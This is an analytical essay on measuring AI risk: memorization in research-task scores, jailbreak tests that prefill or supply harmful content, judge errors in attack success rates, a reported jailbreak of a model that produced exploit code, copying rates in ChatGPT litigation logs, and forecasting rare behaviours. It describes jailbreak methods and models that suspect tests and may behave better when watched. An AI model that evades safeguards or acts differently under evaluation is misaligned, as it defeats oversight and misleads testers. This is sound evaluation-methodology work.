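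By the time Epoch AI finished the write-up, newer models were available whose training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. Astra's write-up did not mention SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's would therefore confuse better research ability with a later training date.

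The task still measured whether the newer models could carry out an idea they knew. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. This is a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model with and without the answer. None of the models that knew the method, from memory or from the prompt, matched the original paper's score, so lack of the idea was not the only obstacle.

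Leaving aside Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data was more recent, all but one of the successful runs in Cybench were on competition tasks published after the models' training cutoffs. The exception was GPT-4o's guided success on a one-time password task from 2022. The guiding questions had told GPT-4o where the flaw was, and its training data may have included the competition's solution, so the run is poor evidence that it could break into an unfamiliar system.

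Testers can avoid the problem by using questions whose answers nobody has published. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post by the group AI as Normal Technology, describes "shadow evaluations", which give agents the central question of a research paper that is not yet public. The group plans to repeat them regularly, which will require new papers each time.

### Reporting an assisted result

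To interpret an assisted score, a reader needs to know what help the model had, what it took to provide, who could provide it, and how the model did without it. In the previous section's example, a model broke into a practice server in 60 percent of runs when the tester named the file and the type of flaw. A report that said only "the model broke into the server" would be true but nearly useless, because it would leave out all of this information.

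A better report would also give the success rates with either hint alone (5 percent) and with neither (0), and the number of runs behind each rate. It could state that naming the file raised the success rate twelvefold, a gain of 3.6 bits, when the model had already been told the type of flaw. The report should also give the cost of each run, the hours an expert spent on the hints, the tools, the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best result. If the tester fine-tuned the model, the report should include the number and source of the examples.

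The rate that best describes the danger depends on who could supply the hints. If a public security notice names the file and the flaw, any attacker can give the model the same hints, and 60 percent is the relevant figure. If only the server's designers know them, 60 percent describes an attack with an insider's help, and the result with no hints is the best estimate for an outsider.

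## Jailbreak tests that supply part of the harmful answer

In many jailbreak tests, the tester writes part of the harmful answer. When such a test succeeds, the model may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

In the earlier example of forging a doctor's prescription, a prefill of a few agreeable words contains almost no information about forgery, but it makes the model much less likely to refuse. An outline gives more information, because its headings list the steps in order. The tester can also paste in the harmful facts, as rough notes to tidy up or a document to summarize, so the model only has to do the writing.

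### Three results that count as a success

| What the model did | What the reply contains | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped its refusal | Agreement, but the content may be vague, wrong or off the subject | The safety training failed on this prompt |
| Added harmful information | Correct details that were not in the prompt | The model has the knowledge and gave it out |
| Rephrased what it was given | The tester's facts in new words | The model will process harmful text, whatever it knows |

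A model must stop refusing before it can add to or rephrase what the evaluators supplied, but it can also stop refusing and do neither. In one experiment, a model agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions and then gave a recipe for a sauce.

### How the judge decides

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as producing the harmful answer. The judge can be a person but is more often software. The simplest software searches the reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. Other judges are classifiers trained to recognize unsafe text, or chatbots given scoring instructions.

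*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that use such tests. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the judge to decide what counted as harmful.

To see how much the judge matters, Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges score identical replies. They gave two small Llama models the 520 harmful requests in a widely used collection called AdvBench, under each of two attacks, which produced 2,080 replies. One attack adds a computer-generated string to the prompt, and the other alters the model's internals to suppress refusals. Neither supplies harmful facts. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 replies to the first attack by hand and found 48 successes. Some of the results for those replies were:

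| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

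The eight judges agreed on 89 percent of the replies, but nearly all of those were clear failures. The judges disagreed on the other 112 replies, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

The human labels show little difference in vulnerability between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Llama 2 appears more vulnerable in the HarmBench scores and less vulnerable in OpenAI Moderation's. HarmBench missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which reads the reply without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

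The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3 percent.

These are old models, and the human labels come from one person, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a point of reference rather than the truth. Large differences still appeared whichever judge was used. All eight judges scored the attack on the model's internals at least 58 percentage points higher than the other attack.

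Some disagreements between judges came from errors, and others from different definitions of success. Some judges check whether the model did what was requested, and others check whether the reply could cause harm. A test that supplies harmful facts also raises the question of whether the harmful part of the reply came from the model. A judge that reads only the reply cannot determine this, and a search for refusal phrases would give a copied paragraph and an original one the same score.

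### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

Studies often break the first condition by counting attempts differently. The attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once, and testers may try each request many times. In one published comparison, a method that varied the sampling settings scored 89 percent with 392 attempts per request, while a rival scored 31 percent with one. If a request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

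Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. They got at least one success for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 percent on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, a tester who reports the best of 50 prefilled replies should also report the best of 50 replies without the prefill.

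The requests themselves may not be harmful. That set of 160 includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found one request, among the set's ten about political activities, where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, errors by the judge can make two equally safe models look different:

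reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (judge's false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models have the same true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each model, but the reported rates are 60 and 46 percent. For the first model, the judge catches 90 percent of the real successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of the failures. For the second, it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately for each model and each type of attack. This check is clearly needed when a prompt is full of harmful facts, because even a useless reply may repeat the prompt's vocabulary.

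False alarms distort the reported success rate most when real successes are rare. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, and the judge labels as successes 90 percent of the real successes and 5 percent of the failures, the reported rate is 5.9 percent, and about five in six of the reported successes are false alarms.

### Whether jailbroken answers are correct

A reply can satisfy a judge and still be wrong, and few testers can tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, applied jailbreaks, and checked the answers that came back. They calculated the loss as:

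jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy before

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures accuracy only among the answers the model gives. If accuracy falls from 90 percent to 45 percent, the tax is 50 percent. All the jailbreaks tested got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92 percent. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes, and those that heavily rewrote the instructions tended to reduce accuracy the most.

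More recent models lose much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues averaged the loss over 28 jailbreaks and five scientific benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason as long as possible, lost 7.7 percent. The loss was greater on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training against harmful requests lost 40 percent. The researchers conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making answers much worse. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may well lose less.

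These benchmarks also supply the correct answer, because all the questions were multiple choice. With four options, picking it out takes at most two bits of information, and random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right. The 7.7 percent therefore shows that Opus 4.6 could still recognize correct answers after a jailbreak, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have written them without the options.

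### How far a success should change the odds

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is unsafe. A success is informative only if it would have been less likely with a safe model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this with two probabilities. The chance that the test procedure produces harm from an unsafe model is q₁, and the chance that it does so from a safe one is q₀. Kaur concentrates on what a failed attack shows, but the same definitions give the rule for a success:

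odds of "unsafe" after a success = odds before × q₁ / q₀

After a failure, the multiplier is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). With rates that Kaur chose as illustrations, and one case added for comparison, the multipliers are:

| q₁ | q₀ | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

If the tester initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was unsafe (odds of 1 to 4), a success in the top row raises that to 69 percent (9 to 4), while a success in the bottom row leaves it at 20 percent because the procedure works equally well on safe models. An attack success rate of 90 percent is compatible with every row, which is why Kaur calls attack success rate the wrong measure of what a test can prove.

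"Unsafe" also needs a definite meaning, because one success can change the odds of different claims by different amounts. Suppose the tester puts every harmful fact in the prompt. The judge then records a success 90 percent of the time for a model that complies with such requests, whether or not it already knew the facts, and 5 percent of the time for a model that resists them. A success multiplies the odds that the model complies by 18. If knowledge and compliance are unrelated, it doesn't change the odds that the model already knew the facts.

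A faulty judge can make a test nearly useless by raising q₀. For example, a judge might wrongly flag 5 percent of the replies from a model that never gives a harmful answer. If the errors are independent and any flagged reply in 50 attempts counts as a failure, the model fails 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Because q₁ cannot exceed 1, such a failure can multiply the odds by no more than 1.09.

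Kaur also warns against counting every message as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different tester or random starting point, with nothing carried over from the first.

### Controls for supplied content

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a model known to have the harmful ability. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate and requires at least three controls when the test supplies content.

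As a control, the tester gives the same prompt to a model that cannot answer the harmful question unaided. If its replies also pass the judge, the prompt supplies enough for a model to succeed without that knowledge. The control model must write fluently and must not refuse, or it will fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge and make the attack look more informative than it is. The control also needs more than a handful of runs. Zero successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent, so even with q₁ at 0.9 the tester could claim a multiplier of only about 6.5.

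The tester can have the judge score the supplied outline or notes alone, as if they were the model's reply. If they pass, a passing score for the actual reply doesn't show whether the model added information. A checklist of the facts a complete answer needs gives a finer comparison. Suppose there are twelve such facts and the prompt contains eight. If the reply contains ten, the model supplied at least two. If the reply contains seven, all from the prompt, the model added none and left one out, though a judge might still score the reply as a success.

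The tester could give the model a harmless task in the same format, such as a bread recipe with the same kind of opening, the same amount of outline and the same proportion of steps missing. Anyone can check whether the model fills the gaps correctly. If it only rephrases the notes, the format probably encourages rephrasing, and a rephrased set of harmful notes is weak evidence of what the model knows. If the judge flags the bread recipe, the tester has found a false positive.

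Nikolić and colleagues used a control of this kind when they reworded school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs. They also reworded the problems to be about harmless subjects such as unicorns, and kept only those that the model could solve in that version. This made odd wording an unlikely explanation for a wrong answer about bombs.

A comparison with weaker models was central to a dispute in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company then tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude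 Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

This result puts q₀ close to 1 for the claim that the jailbreak had released abilities unique to Fable 5, so the demonstration was almost no evidence for that claim. It was still good evidence that a user could get past the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. The account comes from the company with the most to gain from it and does not give the number of attempts each model needed. But the comparison is the right one, and other laboratories can repeat it on the models they have access to.

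### Who can write the start of a reply

A prefill test reflects real use of a model only if someone outside the developer can write the start of the model's reply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because they control all the text the model continues. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports near-perfect success rates for most of the recent models it covers when testers could use a full range of prefills.

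Whether users can prefill the replies of a model hosted by a company depends on the provider and the date. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation recommended prefilling to programmers as an ordinary way to control the format of Claude's replies, though it did not work with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes for a tool used to build AI agents, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling, including the versions offered through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

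Anthropic has also restricted other ways of writing the model's side of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, callers cannot turn off the model's thinking. The system also checks whether they have changed anything before a stored piece of that thinking, and on newer accounts it rejects requests with such changes by default.

A prefill result for a Claude model from early 2025 describes something a customer could do. For Opus 4.6, only Anthropic or someone who had stolen the weights could run the same test. The result might usefully show the developer that the model's refusals depend heavily on the first few words of the reply, but it would not measure a risk from customers. Customers can still ask a model to begin its answer with certain words, but that needs a separate test because the model can decline.

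Models also sometimes detect that they did not write the prefill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9 to 35 percent of the prefills that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models often went back to their usual answer without mentioning that the text had been inserted. A prefill may therefore fail because the model noticed it, and a more natural one might have worked.

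Readers can apply these results correctly only if testers state which version they tested. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has the additional safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models states whether each evaluation used Mythos 5, to measure underlying ability, or Fable 5, to match what the public gets.

### Does any success count?

One could object that these controls are irrelevant. Attackers can write outlines and paste in facts as easily as testers can, so any harmful reply is a failure of the safeguards.

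The objection is right for claims about refusal. As with the blackmail tests, one failure refutes a claim that the model never fails, no matter who wrote the outline. Chouldechova and colleagues accept jailbreak tests as proof that a failure can happen, but criticize comparisons of rates.

Such a test is much weaker as evidence of danger, because an attacker who can supply all the harmful facts already has them. Anthropic's published draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks reflects the same reasoning. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily they could turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could find the technique. If the gain over existing tools is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

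Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Outputs also score lower on the scale if an expert has to pick the good ones from the bad, since the attacker then supplies the judgement.

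A model can help an attacker without adding any facts. A fraudster who supplies a victim's name and bank may want only a convincing letter, and the convincing wording does the harm. Translating or organizing harmful material can also save an attacker a lot of work. Evaluators who count only the facts the model added would miss its contribution in these cases. It is better to compare the reply with what the attacker could have written alone or obtained from a model with no safeguards.

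The objection also assumes that attackers would supply the same content as the testers. An expert's outline is usually correct, but an amateur's may have steps missing or in the wrong order. Testers could allow for this by putting deliberate mistakes in the outline. If the model corrects the mistakes, it is giving the attacker knowledge they lacked. If it keeps them and only improves the writing, a judge may still record a success even though the plan does not work.

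## What models do when no tester is helping

Most chatbot users are not trying to extract an article or get round the chatbot's safety training. Outsiders long had almost no data on how often these users see copied text, but a group of lawsuits has now produced some. In a brief filed in federal court in New York on 23 October 2026 (docket no. 2207), OpenAI said its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions of news publishers' articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes the brief.

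That is 1.2 copies per million conversations. If copies occur independently and at a constant rate, a count of 24 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million (a 95 percent interval). The interval accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. The figure also depends on how often users ask for articles, what the expert counted as a copy, what OpenAI's filters blocked and which conversations were available to sample, and any of these could change it by more than chance would.

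### What the 24 copies measure

Few people ask ChatGPT for old news articles, so a low rate over all conversations doesn't show that the model seldom copies when someone does ask. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers and their expert had expected 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the sampled conversations, or 200 to 1,200, to contain relevant outputs. If the estimate was right and the 24 copies were among those conversations, ChatGPT copied an article in 2 to 12 percent of them. The publishers and their expert made the estimate for planning, before anyone had searched the sample, so these percentages only illustrate how much the rate among relevant conversations can differ from the overall rate.

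The rate also depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per output. In a separate brief against a group of book authors, OpenAI (2026) says that the 20 million conversations contain 95 million outputs. The rate for news articles is therefore 1.2 per million conversations, or about 0.25 per million outputs.

The matching rule determines what counts as a copy. In OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, the longest verbatim passages identified were 29 and 43 words long. A minimum of 37 words, which is usual in extraction research, would exclude the 29-word passage. A minimum of ten words would admit many more matches, including stock phrases and quotations that appeared in hundreds of newspapers.

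Some matches between ChatGPT's replies and published articles may not come from memorization. A user can paste an article into the chat and ask for corrections, and the reply then repeats the user's text. ChatGPT can also fetch a web page while it prepares an answer, in which case the software supplied the text. An expert could estimate how many matches are accidental by using articles published after each conversation as matched controls.

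The logs come from a product with several protections against copying. OpenAI says it removed repeated passages from the training data and trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also screened replies with a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly checking whether a sequence of words is probably on a list. The list held only sequences that OpenAI had identified in internal tests as more likely to be reproduced. The 24 copies got through despite these protections, so the same model could have a higher rate of copying without the filter.

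### The publishers' figures

Experts for the publishers ran their own searches. OpenAI reports their results as percentages, which convert to these rates:

| Expert for | Copies per million conversations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 |
| *The New York Times* and the Daily News group | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 |
| *The Intercept* | 0.02 |

These rates can't be added together or used to rank the publishers, because the publishers own very different numbers of articles and the experts did not all search the same conversations. A rate of 0.02 per million would mean 0.4 copies in 20 million conversations, so the expert for *The Intercept* must have searched a larger set.

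In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, which Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes as predating OpenAI's filter. With the original sample, that makes 108 million. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged copies in those conversations, or about 0.6 per million. OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68. The user may have named the article, which would count as a little help, or the reply may have named it.

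The results for books are similar. OpenAI's expert found 14 exact or nearly exact copies in the 20 million conversations (0.7 per million), and the authors' side found 31 in 108 million (0.3 per million). Twelve of the 14 had 32 words or fewer, and the longest had 122.

Adding the older logs lowered the rate for books, which suggests that the filter is not the main reason for these low rates. If it were, the older logs would probably contain more copies. This evidence is weak, because the two sides may have used different matching rules and people may have used ChatGPT differently in its first months.

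### Deleted and replaced logs

The original sample covers December 2022 to November 2024. It excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The newest model at issue in the litigation is GPT-4o mini, so the figure doesn't show how the models behind ChatGPT today behave.

The missing chats matter mainly if they differ from the others, and the court had already raised a reason they might. In January 2025 it suggested that people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall might delete those conversations, according to the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), a draft order on sampling. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Wang (2025), ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

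The publishers say OpenAI did not comply. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations during the litigation and compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable. They also say it destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the service through which programmers use its models. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations.

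Part of the dispute is about the sample. The publishers say that OpenAI deleted more than a million of the selected conversations before handing them over, and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. These two numbers come to roughly 9 percent of the sample, but elsewhere the publishers' motion gives 10 percent, or more than two million.

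A simple calculation shows how much the replacements could matter. Suppose the original 10 percent had contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest. The overall rate would then be:

0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 12 ≈ 2.3 per million

That is about twice the reported rate, but still very low. The chats that were never eligible for the sample are a bigger unknown, because the public version of the motion redacts their share of all conversations. If they were a third, they would need to contain about 300 copies per million to bring the overall rate to 100 per million, or 1 in 10,000.

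Redactions may have hidden other copies. OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hid many of their names and web domains. A redacted name in the middle of a 40-word match would split it into two shorter matches, which a search for long matches could miss.

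OpenAI has defended its limits on sharing logs as a protection for users' privacy. In its reply to the publishers' sanctions motion, OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The motion was still pending in early September, when the publishers held back their claims against OpenAI about ChatGPT's outputs until the court had ruled on it.

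The experts on both sides found rates of around one per million or less in the conversations that survive. A similar estimate for the lost conversations is not possible from the public filings.

### Tests with ordinary requests

A tester without access to logs can send a model the kind of request an ordinary user might make. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, asking popular chatbots for letters, tutorials, stories and similar texts without supplying any text to continue. They then searched a very large collection of web pages for exact matches of at least 50 characters (about eight words) and calculated the share of each reply inside such a match.

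For some kinds of request, up to 15 percent of the chatbots' text matched something on the web, and in the worst cases the whole reply did. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped far less. Asking the chatbots to be original reduced the average overlap but did not prevent the worst cases.

People also use stock phrases, so the human comparison is a useful control. The chatbots reused more wording than people did, but eight-word matches are too short to show that the chatbots had memorized particular documents. The chatbots in the study are also several generations old.

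More recently, in the litigation, OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected news articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. This is compatible with Aerni and colleagues' result, because they counted any eight-word match with a large part of the web, while OpenAI's expert looked for passages from particular articles.

None of the 68,000 outputs contained a copy, but they were not independent tests, because there were nearly a hundred for each article. If they had been independent, the true rate would probably be below about 44 per million, which is 3 divided by the number of outputs. There may also have been no text to extract from the models for most of the articles. Experts for three of the publisher groups tried to extract copies using more than 250 million prompts, special settings and models that are not public. According to OpenAI, they obtained part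 of the text for less than 2.6 percent of those publishers' articles.

If the same share applies to the 710 articles, at most about 18 of them could have been partly extracted even with a great deal of help, and these would account for roughly 1,800 of the 68,000 outputs. Zero copies in 1,800 outputs is compatible with a copying rate of up to about 1 in 600. The test is good evidence that questions about a typical article do not produce its text, but much weaker evidence about the few articles that the models had memorized.

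Models reproduced much longer passages from books when testers helped. The authors' expert sent the models more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which supplied a passage and asked for the next one. The longest result was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, more than 15 times the longest passage that OpenAI's expert found in the logs.

### Why one in a million is not rare enough

A rate that looks negligible in a test can produce many cases in a widely used product. Suppose a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each query. By the formula used earlier for repeated attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

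| Queries | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |

If a behaviour occurs about once in a million queries, a developer who tests 1,000 queries will almost certainly not see it, although it is nearly certain to appear within ten million. To show with 95 percent confidence, by direct testing, that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need to run about three million queries without a single case.

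According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, the judge noted that OpenAI retains "tens of billions" of consumer logs. If the sample is representative, a rate of 1.2 copied articles per million conversations means about 12,000 in every ten billion. OpenAI could then truthfully call copying very rare even though, as the publishers could point out, it has happened thousands of times.

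### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate such risks without running millions of queries. A test that only records whether a behaviour appeared discards a lot of information. One query may have had a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing it and another a 1-in-a-billion chance, but both are recorded as safe. The method uses the probabilities instead:

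1. The tester draws a sample of queries like those that users will send.
2. For each query, the tester estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the reply shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact text, this is the product of its token probabilities. If it can take many wordings, the tester samples many replies and counts.
3. The tester converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and looks at the highest scores in the sample.
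4. The tester plots the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, and fits a straight line to the points.
5. The tester extends the line to a larger number of queries. The worst of n queries should have a score that a share of about 1/n of all queries exceed.

The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. The method assumes that the highest scores follow a regular pattern, which the tester can extend beyond the sample.

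The double logarithm looks odd, but −log p is the surprise of the behaviour, which earlier sections measured in bits. A straight line in step 4 means that multiplying the number of queries by a fixed amount always multiplies the surprise of the worst query by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a surprise of 30 bits, and the worst of 10,000 has 20 bits. Each hundredfold increase then reduces the surprise by a third:

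| Queries | Surprise of the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 bits | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 20 bits | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million (forecast) | 13.3 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million (forecast) | 8.9 bits | 1 in 500 |

The average risk per query in a test can be a poor guide to the risk in use. As a product gets more use, it receives stranger queries, and the worst of them may be thousands of times as likely to cause trouble as any in the original test.

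Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against what happened with larger sets of queries. They could predict several kinds of harmful behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But a company whose users send billions of queries would have to extrapolate much further from its test.

Forecasting also magnifies small measurement errors. If the tester in the example had measured 21 bits instead of 20 for the worst of 10,000 queries, the forecast for the worst of a million would be 14.7 bits, or about 1 in 27,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

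A more basic limit is that future queries must come from the same population as the sample. If someone publishes a new jailbreak and thousands of people try it, the line fitted to last month's queries will not predict the result.

### A lower bound for one prompt

Step 2 is hard when a behaviour is rare and can be worded in many ways. The tester cannot calculate the behaviour's probability from any single text, and a sample of a thousand replies will probably not contain one case. *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), from the nonprofit AI research laboratory Transluce, addresses this with a "propensity bound", a lower limit on the true probability of the behaviour.

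Transluce trained language models as "investigators", which write realistic prompts meant to bring out a described behaviour. The bound shows whether a prompt is getting closer to doing so, even when ordinary replies never show the behaviour. The calculation works roughly as follows:

1. The tester takes a prompt and has a second model write replies that show the behaviour. This can be a version of the target model that has been steered towards it.
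2. The tester calculates how probable each reply is under the steered model.
3. The tester calculates how probable the same reply is under the original model, which gets only the ordinary prompt.
4. The tester averages the difference between the two.

In the simplest case, where every steered reply shows the behaviour, the bound is:

log₂ P(behaviour) ≥ average of [log₂ P(reply under the original model) − log₂ P(reply under the steered model)]

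Suppose the replies have an average surprise of 60 bits under the original model and 45 bits under the steered one. The difference is 15 bits, so the original model must show the behaviour at a rate of at least 1 in about 33,000 replies to this prompt. It would almost never produce a particular reply with a surprise of 60 bits, but many different wordings would do equally well, and their probabilities add up. The steered model's 45 bits reflect how many such wordings there are.

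The tester helps a lot here, but only in finding the replies. The steering instructions are never in the original model's context, so they cannot raise the probability that the tester measures. This avoids the main problem with a prefill, which can affect that probability because it becomes part of the text the model continues.

Unlike a forecast, the bound doesn't depend on a pattern continuing beyond the data, although averaging over a limited number of replies introduces some sampling error. The bound can also be far too low, so a low value is not evidence that a behaviour is rare. If the steered model writes harmful replies in a style that the original model would never use, the original will give those replies very low probability and the bound will be close to zero.

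The bound also doesn't measure how often the model produces the behaviour without a tester's help, because the investigator searches for prompts that elicit it, and users may never have typed even the ones that look natural. Jones and colleagues' method needs a representative sample of queries for the same reason, and companies can draw one from their logs.

### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use, which is becoming harder to assume. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

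The 96 percent does not show that the model behaved better than it otherwise would have, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. But a small difference in behaviour could make a test very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases and 4 percent of ordinary use, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 percent, while the rate in ordinary use would be 4.8 percent, 24 times as high.

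The test could also overstate the danger, if the model treats a contrived scenario as fiction, as may have happened in the blackmail tests.

Evaluators can check whether suspicion of a test affects a model's behaviour by making the same scenario more or less realistic and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Looking only at the 4 percent of cases without any stated suspicion is less reliable, because those cases may involve easier or more ordinary tasks, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. More realism would not help detect a behaviour so rare that even a million test cases might miss it.

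Awareness of being tested is probably a smaller problem when measuring text copying than when measuring refusals. A model could refuse more readily when it detects signs of a test, but completing a passage because the next words are highly probable does not require it to assess its situation.

### Past users and future attackers

Conversation logs largely avoid the problem of suspicion, because they record people using the product for their own purposes. A company can also test a new model on realistic queries before release by sending it past users' prompts, though later messages in a conversation may not fit if the new model's replies differ from the original ones.

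Logs still show only what people have asked so far. An extraction method that nobody had discovered in 2024 could not have produced any of the 24 copies, however well it worked. Suppose someone publishes a method that succeeds half the time, and one conversation in 10,000 uses it. That method alone would produce 50 copies per million conversations, about 40 times the rate in OpenAI's sample, with no change to the model.

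The same applies to dangerous capabilities, where a single determined user may matter more than millions of ordinary ones. If a log shows no successful attempts to obtain a weapon design, the safeguards may work, or nobody capable of using the design may have tried. Distinguishing these explanations would require counting attempts as well as successes, then testing what a more skilled attacker could add.

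## How courts have treated prompted copies

An extraction test can show what a model has stored, but a court decides whether one party is legally liable to another, based on the evidence they present. A party can therefore present an output that is excellent proof of memorization and still lose the case.

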